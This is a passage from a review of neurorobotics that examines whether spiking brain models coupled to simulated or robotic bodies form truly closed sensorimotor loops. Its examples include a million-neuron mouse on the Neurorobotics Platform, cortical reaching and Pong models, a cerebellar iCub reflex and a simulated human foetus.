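If the minimum is 10 spikes per second and the maximum is 110, a reading of 0 gives 60 spikes per second, or one about every 17 milliseconds. For each output neuron, the decoder keeps a trace that rises with every spike and then decays exponentially. The motor command is a weighted sum of these traces.

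With NEST, this system ran in real time with up to 150,000 encoding neurons firing once or twice a second. These neurons only repeated the spikes they received, so the test measured the capacity of the connection and gives little indication of how fast a brain model would run. When Weidel and colleagues used NEURON, a simulator designed for more detailed cells, the system stopped running in real time at about 1,000 neurons.

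Falotico and colleagues knew of this work but left MUSIC out of the first release because direct communication with the two simulators was easier to develop. The later experience on Piz Daint partly supports the criticism. Feldotto and colleagues name the 20-millisecond stops as one reason why NEST ran less efficiently on the platform than by itself. They also name the exchange of data only after both simulators have stopped, and the sending of messages as text over a web connection. They did not run the same model through MUSIC, so the size of the loss of efficiency is unclear.

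### A million neurons and one forelimb

The brain model in the 2022 benchmark represents a circuit that mammals use to control movement. The circuit runs from the cortex through the basal ganglia and cerebellum, and back to the cortex via the thalamus. The basal ganglia help select actions, and the cerebellum helps coordinate and adapt movements. The modelled cortex covers one square millimetre, and the group scaled the other regions in proportion.

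| Region | Neurons | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Primary motor cortex | 58,805 | 5.8% |
| Primary somatosensory cortex | 94,396 | 9.4% |
| Thalamus | 12,288 | 1.2% |
| Basal ganglia | 10,976 | 1.1% |
| Cerebellum | 829,440 | 82.5% |
| Total | 1,005,905 | 100% |

The model has 1,588,469,795 synapses and uses integrate-and-fire point neurons. More than four-fifths of the neurons are in the cerebellum, and only about 153,000 are cortical. Feldotto and colleagues tuned random background spikes and constant currents until the average firing rates resembled those of a resting animal. They acknowledge that a few populations may still have fired too much, and they call the model a first version for benchmarking.

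The virtual setup copies a laboratory apparatus in which a restrained mouse moves a joystick for a reward. The group anchored the virtual mouse so that only its left forelimb can move. Eight muscles move the limb, two for each axis of rotation. A ball joint fastens the foot to the joystick, so the mouse cannot miss it or let go.

Only the elongated neurogliaform cells in the brain model, which are inhibitory neurons in the top layer of the motor cortex, controlled the limb. In a living mouse, these cells act on their neighbours, while pyramidal-tract neurons in a deeper layer carry commands out of the cortex. The model contains pyramidal-tract neurons, but the group did not use them to drive the muscles. They call their connection between brain and muscles "naive" and made it to give the computers a realistic load.

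A script determined the course of the run:

- From 0 to 0.1 seconds, it sent a base activation to all eight muscles to steady the body.
- From 0.1 seconds, a leaky integrator read out the inhibitory cells, and its voltage, limited to values between 0 and 1, set the activation of three muscles. The script kept the extra input to the cells at zero.
- At 0.5 seconds, the script set the generators that feed these cells to 5,000 spikes per second. The cells fired more, the three muscles contracted and the forelimb pushed the joystick forwards.

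The run ended after one simulated second. Brain and body exchanged data every 20 milliseconds, which makes 50 cycles.

The group repeated the benchmark eight times, varying the number of NEST processes, the parallel copies of the program that share the neurons among them. With one process, the real-time factor was about 0.0069, so the simulated second took about 145 seconds to run. The best result was about 0.048, or about 21 seconds, with 32 processes. With 64 it took slightly longer, probably because communication between the computers outweighed the gain from adding processes.

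At the best speed, simulating each 20-millisecond cycle took about 0.42 seconds. The physics simulator needed only 0.02 to 0.08 seconds of that and spent the rest waiting for the brain simulation. Including loading the network and starting the experiment, the fastest runs took roughly 100 seconds. Each run simulated one push of a joystick and, with 64 processes, used about 1,450 kilojoules (0.4 kilowatt-hours).

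Feldotto and colleagues knew of no larger embodied model built with the same tools, although a simulated human foetus from another group had 2.6 million neurons. They note that a whole mouse brain would need about 70 times as many neurons as their model, and they think Piz Daint could have approached this scale with a large enough budget. An earlier version of the same brain model without a body had already reached 51 million neurons on Japan's K computer.

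### The intervention test

Suppose a researcher repeats the run with the same random numbers but locks the joystick just before the push, so the forelimb stays still. The neurons still receive the same background spikes, constant currents and burst at 0.5 seconds, so they all fire exactly as before, which means the loop is open by the intervention test.

Feldotto and colleagues describe how the motor cortex drives the muscles, how they recorded its activity and how the script stimulated it, but they describe no signal from the muscles, the limb or the joystick to any neuron. In terms of the four equations, the neurons update, the readout produces a command and the body moves, but a prepared sequence u(t) replaces the sensory input. The 94,396 neurons of the somatosensory cortex therefore receive no information about touch or limb position.

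The run therefore included a body but no closed loop. The tests show that the software can keep a million neurons and a body in step and send commands one way between them, which falls short of the group's conclusion that they demonstrate the platform's capacity for closed-loop neuroscience at scale. The group's other benchmark ran a random network of 225,000 neurons while a four-wheeled robot, connected to nothing, stood in a virtual room to give the physics simulator something to process.

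Adding transfer functions to carry joint angles and muscle lengths to the somatosensory cortex would probably have required little extra computing time, since the existing ones ran quickly compared with the neuron simulation. It is harder to decide how those signals should reach the cortex, because in an animal they pass through the spinal cord and brainstem first. Feldotto and colleagues suggest that a detailed model of the spinal cord would be a valuable addition.

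### Whiskers that feel what they touch

Researchers had already used the platform to connect much smaller neural models to bodies in closed loops. Antonietti, Geminiani and colleagues (2022) gave a virtual mouse four movable whiskers in *Brain-Inspired Spiking Neural Network Controller for a Neurorobotic Whisker System*. The neural model has about 600 neurons for sensing and moving the whiskers and about 2,300 in a simplified cerebellum. The body is less mouse-like than the circuit, at 140 centimetres from nose to tail and with rigid rods for whiskers. A real mouse uses the bending of its whiskers to recognise shapes.

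One neuron, firing four times a second, sets the rhythm of the whiskers. It excites one group of motor neurons that push each whisker forwards and, 50 milliseconds later, another group that pulls it back. A transfer function converts their firing rates into a turning force:

torque = 0.0015·(rate of forward group) − 0.001·(rate of backward group)

with rates in spikes per second and torque in newton-metres. A second transfer function carries information back. It reads each whisker's angle, whether the whisker is touching something and how far from the snout the contact is. Different sensory neurons then signal the start of a contact, its end, continuing pressure and the whisker's position.

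This feedback keeps the whiskers in contact with objects. In the physics simulator, a rigid whisker bounces off whatever it hits, but the contact neurons excite the forward group and inhibit the backward group, which presses the whisker against the object. If a researcher held the whiskers still, these contact signals would change or disappear, so this loop passes the intervention test.

Antonietti and colleagues then simulated an experiment in which mice had learned to lick for water when a bar stood in one position and not in another. In the simulation, a response earned a reward when the bar was on the left but not when it was on the right. The virtual mouse responded by raising its head whenever the output neurons of the cerebellum fired faster than 80 spikes per second.

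Learning took place at the synapses onto the Purkinje cells, which inhibit those output neurons. A reward activated a separate group of neurons, and their spikes weakened the synapses that had just been active. The Purkinje cells then inhibited the output neurons less, which made the same response more likely next time. Without a reward, the active synapses grew stronger and the response became less likely.

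The team ran 270 trials with the normal model and 270 with an impaired one, in which synapses could strengthen at only a tenth of the normal rate, and repeated each series ten times. At first, both models responded to either bar. The normal model learned to hold back on unrewarded trials faster and more reliably. Living mice show a similar difference when a genetic change impairs the same kind of plasticity, although they also miss some rewarded trials and the model did not.

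The comparison is evidence about plasticity. Antonietti and colleagues did not replay recorded touch signals to the model, so they did not measure what live feedback added to its learning. The cerebellum, the part of the model that learned, also had no control over the whiskers, which moved in a fixed rhythm. The model has no cortex, which Antonietti and colleagues say rules out studying how an animal deliberately changes its whisking, though they cite evidence that animals can learn a whisker task without the relevant sensory cortex.

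On a desktop computer, 540 simulated seconds took about 140 minutes, a real-time factor of about 0.06. The million-neuron model ran at a similar speed on the supercomputer, with a factor of 0.048, so 540 seconds would take a little over three hours. A learning experiment with the larger model would thus have been feasible in principle, though simulating changes in the synapses would slow it down.

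### A stroke-rehabilitation mouse with a recorded cortex

The platform's stroke-rehabilitation mouse had one closed loop and one open loop. *Experimental and Computational Study on Motor Control and Recovery After Stroke* (Allegra Mascaro, Falotico and colleagues, 2020) began with two healthy living mice. Each mouse had one forepaw fastened to a slide. A motor pulled the slide forwards, and the mouse earned a reward by pulling it back. The team recorded the force, the slide's position and the spikes of fewer than 20 neurons in the motor cortex.

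In the simulation, those recordings took the place of a cortical model. The team made 100 copies of each recorded neuron, shifted the copies' spikes by a few milliseconds so that they would not all fire together, and fed them into a spiking model of the spinal cord. The simulation thus had fewer than 2,000 cortical spike sources, none of which could respond to input. The spinal cord model controlled four muscles at the shoulder and elbow of a virtual forelimb. Simulated muscle spindles detected each muscle's length and contraction speed and sent signals back to the motor neurons of the spinal cord.

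The virtual mouse reproduced every pull in the trial that the team reports, with a mean error of 13% in the slide's position. The two pulling muscles received the same commands from the cortex, but feedback made their activity differ because their spindles sensed different movements. The accuracy of the pulls is weaker evidence for the model, since the team had adjusted the connections from the cortex by hand until the muscle activity matched the forces they had recorded.

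If a researcher held the slide still, the spindle signals would change and the spinal motor neurons would respond, but the cortical spikes would continue as recorded, like the replayed error signal in the example of the eye and the light. The living cortex was receiving signals from a real paw on a real slide when the team recorded it. In the simulation, the recorded cortical activity is a fixed input, and the only closed loop runs through the spinal cord. The team's name for its framework, "Embodied brain closed loop", partly refers to the exchange of results between real and simulated experiments. The paper also contains models of cortex after a stroke, but these were not connected to the virtual limb.

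A companion study, *Towards in-silico robotic post-stroke rehabilitation for mice* (Vannucci, Pasquini and colleagues, 2020), tried to extend the method to injured animals. It used recordings from two healthy mice and from four that had suffered a stroke about a week earlier. With the healthy recordings, the simulation reproduced most of the pulls, at a real-time factor of about 0.1. The average percentage error in the slide's position was 32%, a different measure from the 13% in the other study. With the recordings from injured mice, the simulation reproduced none of the pulls, because the muscles never became active enough to release the virtual slide.

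The injured mice themselves had still pulled, though slowly and weakly. Their neurons fired less than those of healthy mice, and the firing no longer matched the timing of the force. Vannucci and colleagues conclude that other parts of the brain must have contributed to the movement and that a simulation of recovery has to include them. The failure may also be partly due to the small number of recorded neurons, or to the fixed level of muscle activity that the simulation required before it released the slide.

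A recording cannot show how the cortex would have reacted to a failed pull. Allegra Mascaro and colleagues planned to replace the recording with a spiking model of the motor areas, and to send information about muscle activity and limb movement back to the sensorimotor regions of a simulated brain.

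## Cortical models that move arms, play games and drive robots

The closed loops on the Neurorobotics Platform ran through a spinal cord or a whisker circuit and bypassed the cortex. Other groups have put a spiking model of cortex inside the loop, so that the signals the simulated neurons receive depend on their own recent activity. These models have about 700 to 13,000 point neurons, far fewer than the million in the platform's simulated mouse. They have learned to reach for a target and to hit a ball, with mixed success.

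### A motor cortex that learns to reach

William Lytton's group at SUNY Downstate built its arm controller in stages. *Reinforcement Learning of Targeted Movement in a Spiking Neuronal Model* (Chadderdon, Neymotin and colleagues, 2012) trained a model of motor cortex to rotate a forearm with a single joint. *Reinforcement learning of 2-joint virtual arm reaching in motor cortex simulation* (Neymotin, Chadderdon and colleagues, 2012) added a shoulder. *Cortical Spiking Network Interfaced with Virtual Musculoskeletal Arm and Robotic Arm* (Dura-Bernal, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) replaced these simple arms with a model of a man's arm that has bones, muscles and tendons and bends at the shoulder and elbow in a horizontal plane.

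The network has 704 units. Of these, 192 are spike generators that signal muscle length, 256 are neurons standing for somatosensory cortex, and 256 are neurons standing for motor cortex. Network and arm exchange data every 10 milliseconds of simulated time:

1. The arm program sends the average muscle length in each of four groups, which bend and straighten the two joints. Each group has 48 spike generators, and each generator fires at 100 spikes per second when the length falls within its own band of 8.3 millimetres. The bands overlap by half, so any length activates about two generators.
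2. The generators excite the sensory neurons, which combine the four lengths into a signal of the arm's posture and excite the motor neurons.
3. A transfer function counts the recent spikes of the 48 excitatory motor neurons assigned to each muscle group and scales the count to a muscle excitation between 0 and 1.
4. The muscles respond with a lag, and their force also depends on their length and speed of contraction. The arm moves, which changes the muscle lengths.

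The loop passes the intervention test, because holding the arm still would change which generators fire. The program uses the joint angles to calculate where the hand is and whether to reward the network, but no neuron receives them.

The network learns through spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which changes a synapse according to the order and interval of the spikes in the two neurons it connects. When the receiving neuron fires shortly after the sending one, the program tags the synapse with an eligibility trace, a marker that fades with time. A reward signal strengthens the tagged synapses if the hand has just moved closer to the target, and a punishment signal weakens them if it has moved away. To give the network movements to learn from, the team added noise to the motor neurons of one randomly chosen muscle group at a time, for up to 1.5 seconds.

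After 360 simulated seconds of training, 29 of 30 networks took less than a second to bring the hand within 4 centimetres of a target on the left, which started 15 centimetres away. For a target at the bottom, 26 of 30 succeeded. Untrained networks moved the arm at random. With the older, simpler arm, 28 networks reached the left target and 27 reached the bottom one, so the realistic arm did not make the task easier to learn.

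The realistic arm did make the movements smoother. The team measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, on a scale that ignores the speed and length of the movement. The simple arm scored 28.1 and the realistic arm 0.76. An untrained network scored 1.72 with the realistic arm, so most of the smoothness came from the muscles and the arm's inertia rather than from what the neurons had learned.

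Each network learned a single target from a single starting posture. The target's position is not part of the network's input and affects the neurons only through the reward. A network could in principle succeed by producing the same burst of commands every time, so the scores do not show how much the trained neurons relied on the muscle signals.

### A copying robot and a damaged network

Dura-Bernal and colleagues also had a robotic arm copy the virtual one. The software sent the virtual joint angles to the robot, whose own controller worked out the motor forces. The robot followed the virtual arm with a delay of 312 milliseconds and an average error of about 2 degrees. As the team says, the physical part of the system was open loop, meaning that no signal returned from the robot to the neurons. If someone had grabbed the robotic arm, the virtual arm would have continued its reach and the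 neurons would have fired as before.

The team describes the system as running in real time, which is nearly right. New angles were due every 10 milliseconds of simulated time but reached the robot every 15 milliseconds on average, so the robot moved at about two-thirds of the speed of the simulated reach (a real-time factor of about 0.66).

In a later study, *Restoring Behavior via Inverse Neurocontroller in a Lesioned Cortical Spiking Model* (Dura-Bernal, Li and colleagues, 2016), the group damaged the network by removing 5% or 10% of the excitatory sensory neurons, or the same share of all 21,588 connections. To repair its behaviour, they stimulated the surviving sensory neurons in many patterns, recorded how the motor neurons responded, and used the results to calculate which stimulation would bring back the original motor activity. Applying this stimulation for a fifth of a second early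 in the reach cut the hand's mean final distance from the target from 5.47 to 2.51 centimetres.

The study also found that, across 800 random disturbances, networks whose motor spikes stayed close to the original pattern tended to reach more accurately, but the strongest correlation was only 0.57. Similar spikes could still produce different movements, because a spike's effect depends on the state of the muscles and the arm when it arrives.

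### A larger motor cortex with two targets

The group added a signal that selects the target, so that one network could reach for more than one. Dura-Bernal, Kerr and colleagues (2015) outlined a motor cortex of 10,000 neurons with this signal in *Large-scale M1 microcircuit model with plastic input connections from biological PMd neurons*. Dura-Bernal, Neymotin and colleagues gave full results for a version with 6,208 neurons in *Evolutionary algorithm optimization of biological learning parameters in a biomimetic neuroprosthesis*. The neurons are of four types, arranged in layers, and their connections are taken mainly from measurements in mammals. Neurons in layer 5B send commands to the muscles through a simulated spinal cord of 1,536 neurons. This is closer to the anatomy than the million-neuron mouse, in which inhibitory cortical cells drove the muscles.

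The team had recorded 96 neurons in a macaque's premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, while the animal reached left or right. Playing back one recording or the other selected the direction of the model's reach. The larger model therefore has an open loop for choosing the target and a closed loop for the muscle signals.

Two targets proved much harder than one, and networks that did best on one target did badly on the other. The team scored each network from 0, for a fast straight reach to the wrong target, to 1, for a fast straight reach to the right one. An arm that never moves scores 0.508. Reaches by real monkeys, scaled for distance, would score 0.685. The best network scored 0.619, about 63% of the way from the motionless arm to the monkeys. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the settings and keeps the best, took 942 generations to find the ten learning settings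 behind that score.

Some models avoid part of this difficulty by starting with the skill built in. The REACH model, which combines premotor cortex, motor cortex and cerebellum, can adapt an arm's movements to an unexpected force, but its makers had to program the basic movements first. Sunagawa and Yamazaki (2019, *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*) added a model of the basal ganglia so that REACH could learn those movements from scratch.

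### Learning to hit a ball

The arm models receive signals from their muscles but no visual input. In *Training a spiking neuronal network model of visual-motor cortex*, Anwar, Caby and colleagues (2022) built a model that receives images from a screen and has no muscles. It plays a game like Pong without an opponent, moving a racket up and down to hit a bouncing ball. Moving the racket changes the next image the model receives.

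The first version has about 13,300 neurons and passes signals mostly in one direction:

- 6,400 visual neurons respond to positions on the screen, and 3,200 respond to movement in one of eight directions. Ordinary image-processing software calculates those directions.
- Two association layers of 1,400 neurons each combine the visual signals.
- In the motor area, 300 excitatory neurons stand for "up" and 300 for "down", alongside 300 inhibitory neurons. Every 20 milliseconds, the program compares the firing of the two excitatory groups and moves the racket in the direction of the more active one.

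The model earned a point for each hit and lost one for each miss. It also received a small reward for every move towards the place where the ball was going to arrive, and a smaller punishment for every move away. The game software calculated that place, so the reward gave the model a good deal of help. This version still did not learn when all the motor neurons received the same reward. It learned only when the reward went to the group of motor neurons that had caused the move and the other group received a weaker signal of the opposite sign.

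A second version, with about 8,650 neurons, has connections within areas and back from later areas to earlier ones. It learned from hits and misses alone, with the same reward for every group. For that it needed a longer memory of which synapses had been active. The change in a synapse is proportional to

r·e^(−Δt/τ)

where r is the reward or punishment, Δt the time since the program tagged the synapse, and τ the time constant of the eligibility trace. The first version used a τ of 50 milliseconds. If a reward comes one second after the relevant spikes, that leaves about two billionths of the trace. With the 10 seconds used in the second version, 90% remains.

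To measure learning, Anwar and colleagues froze the synapses and compared play before and after training from several starting positions of ball and racket. Both versions had clearly learned, though they still missed more balls than they hit. The first improved from 0.35 hits per miss to 0.8 (about 26% of balls to 44%), and the second from 0.26 to 0.52 (about 21% to 34%).

The averages hide large differences between shots. During the first version's training, the ball took 86 different paths at least five times each. The model never learned to return the ball on 26 of them, most of which led towards the corners. It learned some others and then forgot them. One path came up 43 times and the model hit the ball every time, including the first, so its initial wiring must already have produced the right response.

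These controls show that synaptic changes improved the model's play, but not that it had to control the racket to learn. To test that, Anwar and colleagues would have had to train another network on a replay of the same pictures and rewards.

The simulated neurons ran slower than real time, which held up the game. On 30 processor cores, 500 simulated seconds took three to six hours, a real-time factor of 0.02 to 0.05. Twenty training sessions of that length therefore took at least two and a half days.

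### Robots that cannot wait

Gerald Edelman, Jeffrey Krichmar and their colleagues put simulated nervous systems into a series of physical robots named Darwin. In *Neurorobotics—A Thriving Community*, Krichmar (2018) recalls a definition that he, Anil Seth and Olaf Sporns proposed in 2004: a neurorobotic device performs a task in a structured environment and is controlled by a simulated nervous system that reflects the brain's architecture and dynamics to some degree. The definition requires a body and a task but sets no minimum level of neural detail.

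The robot Darwin X modelled the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory for places. It had a camera, whiskers, a compass and a laser range finder, and some of its simulated neurons came to fire at particular locations, as place cells do in rats. According to *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, researchers could trace every neuron that led to this firing, and found that very different patterns of activity produced the same place response on different trials. When they disabled one or more senses, the robot's behaviour and place activity stayed stable. Good performance in a robot with several senses therefore does not show which signals it depends on.

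*Imagery May Arise from Associations Formed through Sensory Experience* describes Darwin XIII, a humanoid robot 50 centimetres tall. Its spiking network ran on a separate desktop computer and learned sequences of images for a test of mental rotation. The robot saw an object for one second and, after a one-second gap, saw either the same object, perhaps turned to a new angle, or a different one. If they matched, it had two seconds to make a particular arm movement. Although the robot had a physical body and a camera, this part of the task was not a closed loop, because the movement came after the last picture and nothing the robot did could affect what it saw before it answered.

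WhiskEye is a wheeled robot modelled on a rat, with two cameras and 24 whiskers that sweep back and forth. *Multimodal Representation Learning for Place Recognition Using Deep Hebbian Predictive Coding* describes how a model of several brain regions steered it. When a whisker touched something, the model treated that location as more important and turned the robot's nose towards it. This brought more whiskers into contact, so the loop between sensing and movement was closed. A separate network learned to recognise places from the robot's camera images and touch signals, but did not control its movements. In *A Spiking Neural Network Model of Rodent Head Direction*, a simulated WhiskEye on the Neurorobotics Platform supplied camera images to a spiking model of the neurons that signal which way an animal is facing.

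*VOR Adaptation on a Humanoid iCub Robot using a Spiking Cerebellar Model* (Naveros, Luque and colleagues, 2019) describes a clearer case of spiking neurons that learn while controlling a robot in real time. The model was a cerebellum of 2,700 units, with no cortex, and the robot was the iCub, a child-sized humanoid. The task was the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which turns the eyes against the head's movement so that the image on the retina stays still.

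The robot's head turned from side to side, or up and down, once a second. One set of fibres carried the head's speed to the network. Another carried the error, the mismatch between the movements of head and eyes, and this signal adjusted the synapses through STDP. The software calculated the error from the measured movements, without using the cameras. At first the eyes moved with the head, and the error fibres fired about 10 times a second. After 300 one-second trials, the eyes' movement was almost exactly opposite to the head's, and the error fibres fired once or twice a second. The head followed a fixed pattern whatever the neurons did, so the network's output affected its input only through the error signal.

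The team used a biological delay to help the simulation keep up with the robot. In an animal, about 100 milliseconds pass between a sensation and the movement it causes. The robot's delay was 15 milliseconds, so the simulation could run up to 85 milliseconds ahead and store its commands. If a burst of spikes used up this lead, a supervising program switched off learning, and if that was not enough, it stopped delivering spikes and updating neurons. In a test with a simulated iCub, the network ran normally for 98.69% of the time, without learning for 1.27%, and with missing spikes for 0.04%. These interruptions had a negligible effect on the eye movements.

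### What neuromorphic chips change

Neuromorphic chips have circuits that behave like simple spiking neurons. These circuits work in parallel and exchange messages when a neuron fires, which makes the chips fast and energy-efficient. Both qualities matter in a battery-powered robot. Intel's first Loihi chip has about 131,000 neurons, ten times as many as the racket-ball model.

Amaya and von Arnim (2023), in *Neurorobotic reinforcement learning for domains with parametrical uncertainty*, connected a device with two of these chips to a simulated robot arm on the Neurorobotics Platform. The arm had to find a hole and insert a peg, with half a millimetre to spare, using the forces it sensed. The controller has 732 neurons in four layers and is not a model of cortex. They trained it on an ordinary computer before moving it to the chip, so no learning happened on the chip.

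Chips like Loihi let networks of point neurons run faster. They do little for biophysically detailed models, because Loihi uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and its synaptic strengths have at most nine bits of precision.

### Detail against speed

In these examples, a more detailed model of the brain goes with a simpler body, a slower loop or no loop at all.

| Model | Neural units | Body | Real-time factor |
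|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellar reflex (Naveros and colleagues) | 2,700, without branching shapes | Head and eyes of a physical robot | 1 |
| Reaching (Dura-Bernal and colleagues) | 704, without branching shapes | Virtual arm with two joints and muscles | about 0.66 |
| Racket-ball, first version (Anwar and colleagues) | about 13,300, without branching shapes | Racket that moves up and down | 0.02 to 0.05 |
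| Detailed motor cortex (Doherty and colleagues) | 10,073, some with over 700 compartments | None | about 0.00014 |

The model in the last row comes from the same laboratory as the arm models, but it has more realistic neurons and no arm. Dura-Bernal, Neymotin and colleagues (2023), in *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits*, built it to predict how different types of cell in the motor cortex behave in resting and moving mice. Doherty, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex*, used it to study Parkinson's disease. One simulated second took about two hours on a 64-node supercomputer. The researchers produce the model's "movement" state by changing the input from the thalamus and imitating the effect of noradrenaline, a neuromodulator.

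A limited search of preprints in late 2026 found no biophysically detailed model of mammalian cortex in closed loop with a body, though one may exist. The largest detailed models follow the same pattern as the motor cortex model. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* presents a model of the somatosensory cortex with 4.2 million detailed neurons, which the researchers tested with stimuli they supplied. Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe fly and worm nervous systems coupled to bodies, but these animals' brains are far smaller than a mammal's.

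Computing time explains part of this gap. At two hours per simulated second, the 360 seconds of training that the small reaching network needed would take 30 days. At the speed of the Fugaku model of the whole mouse cortex, the same training would take a little over three hours, which would be feasible with a virtual arm.

Finding settings that work is probably the greater obstacle. The best two-target network emerged after 942 generations of ten candidates, and the computer had to train and test each candidate afresh. At three hours each, those more than 9,000 training runs would take over three years if they ran one after another. The Fugaku model would also need synapses that can change.

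It is unclear how much added detail would help. Almani and colleagues list among the field's open questions how much anatomical and biophysical detail network and body models need. The reaching experiments provide a little evidence about the body, since adding detail to the arm changed how it moved but hardly changed how often it reached the target. These studies provide no comparable evidence about neurons, because none of them tested a simple and a detailed cortex with the same arm.

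## Experiments that change the body or cut the loop in simulation

The reaching, racket-ball and robot models differ in their neurons, bodies and tasks, so comparing them cannot show what a body contributes. A better-controlled experiment keeps the neural model the same and changes only what it connects to. Researchers have moved a simulated body to new surroundings, altered its sense organs, or replaced live signals with recorded ones.

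### A foetal cortex in a womb and on a bed

Yamada, Kanazawa and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments in *An Embodied Brain Model of the Human Foetus* (2016). Their simulated body represents a foetus at 32 weeks of gestation, with 21 rigid parts, 390 muscles and 3,000 touch sensors. It floats in a model womb, an elastic membrane full of fluid that supports the body and resists its movements.

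The model cortex has 2.6 million leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons and 5.3 billion synapses. Its surface shape and the long-range connections between its areas come from brain scans of 15 preterm infants. The cortex has no layers, and the model leaves out the structures beneath it.

Signals pass through the model as follows:

1. In a model of the spinal cord, each muscle has its own oscillator, a circuit that produces a rhythm and makes the muscle contract.
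2. The body moves, pushing against the fluid, the membrane and itself.
3. Sensors in each muscle send signals back to that muscle's oscillator and alter its rhythm. The oscillators have no direct connections to one another, so they interact only through the body.
4. The spinal cord also relays touch and proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement, to the somatosensory cortex. There, STDP changes the synapses between excitatory neurons.

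After a burst of random input to its motor neurons, the simulated foetus kept moving without further prompting. On several measures, its movements resembled those of human foetuses.

The team then let the cortex learn for 1,000 simulated seconds, with the foetus either in the womb or lying on a flat, rigid bed. The body, the neurons, the learning rule and the initial synapses were the same in both cases. The team ran each version five times and got consistent results.

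To test what the cortex had learned, Yamada and colleagues froze its synapses and fed in signals from the head, arms, trunk or legs. They divided the cortex into blocks of 30 neurons and counted a block as responsive if its firing rose more than three standard deviations above its spontaneous level. After learning in the womb, each body part had more blocks that responded specifically to it.

For proprioception, the team also looked for blocks that responded to signals from the whole body but not from any single part. These made up 21.1% of the responsive blocks after learning in the womb and 32.0% after learning on the bed (p = 0.031). Learning in the womb thus led the cortex to represent the parts of the body more separately.

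The final test involved vision, which had played no part in the learning. The team put both trained cortices into identical models of a newborn's body lying on a bed and moved the right arm. The womb-trained cortex had more regions than the other that responded only when seeing and feeling the arm were combined.

### Why the womb and the bed teach different things

STDP responds to the timing of spikes, so what a cortex learns depends heavily on which of its inputs tend to be active together. The surroundings affect this in two ways.

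The first concerns touch. When an arm moves through fluid, the fluid presses on the skin all along it and activates many touch sensors at once. An arm moving through air activates almost none until it hits something. Touch signals within a body part were therefore much more strongly correlated in the womb.

The second concerns proprioception. A floating foetus can often move one limb without disturbing the others, but when a foetus on a bed pushes down with a leg, its trunk shifts too. Muscle signals from different parts of the body were therefore more correlated on the bed, and the cortex learned to respond to them as a group. Correlations within a single body part did not differ significantly between floating and lying on the bed.

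In the test of responses to body parts, Yamada and colleagues took the test signals from each cortex's own training environment. The womb-trained cortex therefore received the more correlated touch signals, which may excite more neurons regardless of learning. The test with vision is a fairer comparison because both cortices were in the same kind of body on the same kind of bed.

Both versions of the experiment included a body, so the results concern the effect of the body's surroundings. The team could have tested whether the correlations alone are enough by training a third cortex on artificial spikes that had the same correlations but did not come from a body.

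### The cortex did not move the foetus

The body affected what the simulated cortex learned, but the cortex could produce lifelike spontaneous activity without a body or sensory input. Before the learning experiment, the team ran the cortex alone. They gave every neuron random spikes for a tenth of a second, at an average rate of one per second, and then cut off all input. The cortex stayed active for the 60 seconds they analysed. Its excitatory neurons fired 1.2 times a second on average. The irregular timing of the spikes, the spread of firing rates and the balance between excitation and inhibition all resembled recordings from living animals.

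The cortex also did not control the body. Yamada and colleagues describe how the spinal cord generates the muscle commands and sends signals up to the cortex, but they describe no commands coming down. Kuniyoshi, the senior member of the team, confirms this in *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour* (2019), where he writes that the cortex was "passively learning". The team assumed no cortical control of movement because the nerve fibres from the cortex to the spinal cord are still immature at this age. Park, Mori and colleagues describe the model in the same way in *Chaotic itinerancy within the coupled dynamics* (2017), saying that the cortex supplies only a constant input to the spinal neurons and so cannot influence the movements.

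The intervention test therefore gives different results for the spinal cord and the cortex. If a researcher changed the firing of the spinal motor neurons, the foetus would move differently and its sensors would send different signals. Changing the firing of the cortex would affect neither the movement nor the signals. The loop is closed for the spinal cord and open for the cortex, as in the stroke-rehabilitation mouse.

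Nothing the cortex did could change the signals it received, so an identical cortex would have learned exactly the same things from a recording of the 1,000 seconds of touch and muscle signals, without the foetus. The experiment provides good evidence that a body gives its signals a structure from which a cortex can learn, but none that a cortex learns more when it controls the body.

A more recent simulator could supply such recordings for infants. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026) describes a muscle-and-bone model of a young body that follows the recorded joint angles of real babies and generates the touch, vision and proprioception that go with those movements. A cortical model that learned from these signals would be as passive as the foetal cortex.

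Kuniyoshi also describes an earlier foetus model in which the part that learned did affect the movements. Its body was simpler and its neurons did not produce individual spikes. Every touch sensor was connected to every motor neuron and oscillator, and a connection grew stronger when both its ends were active together. The team compared two bodies, one with touch sensors concentrated on the face, hands and feet, as in humans, and one with sensors spread evenly. In both bodies, jerky limb movements became more common first and hand-to-face touches later, but both increases were larger with the human arrangement. A sensitive hand sends strong touch signals whenever the arm moves, which strengthens the connections that move the arm and so leads to more touch. The experiment shows that a body's design can affect what a closed loop learns, though the part that learned represented the spinal cord,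 not the cortex.

Park and colleagues varied the strength of the loop itself. They attached a network of oscillating units to a simulated snake-like robot. Each unit connected to a muscle receives the input

S = α·I + (1 − α)·N

where I is the signal from the muscle, N is the average input from other units in the network, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the units would ignore the body, and at α = 1 those attached to muscles would ignore the rest of the network. The number of distinct movement patterns and the time the robot spent in each depended on α and on how the units were wired together.

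### Robots that follow an old motor signal

In *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, Lungarella and Sporns (2006) cut the loop on the motor side. They used a small humanoid robot with a camera on its head and a red ball attached to its arm. Every ten time steps, the arm jumped to a new position. A vision program located the ball and turned the head to face it. In the comparison condition, a motor signal from an earlier run drove the head, so its movements were typical but did not depend on where the ball was.

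The researchers measured the flow of information with transfer entropy, which is the amount, in bits, by which the recent past of one signal improves the prediction of another beyond what the second signal's own past allows. With the loop intact, information flowed from the camera image to the head's movements and, one step later, from the movements back to the image. The image also had less random variation and stronger dependence between pixels near its centre. With the old motor signal, the flow from image to movement largely disappeared. A little information still flowed from movement to image, because turning the head still shifted the scene.

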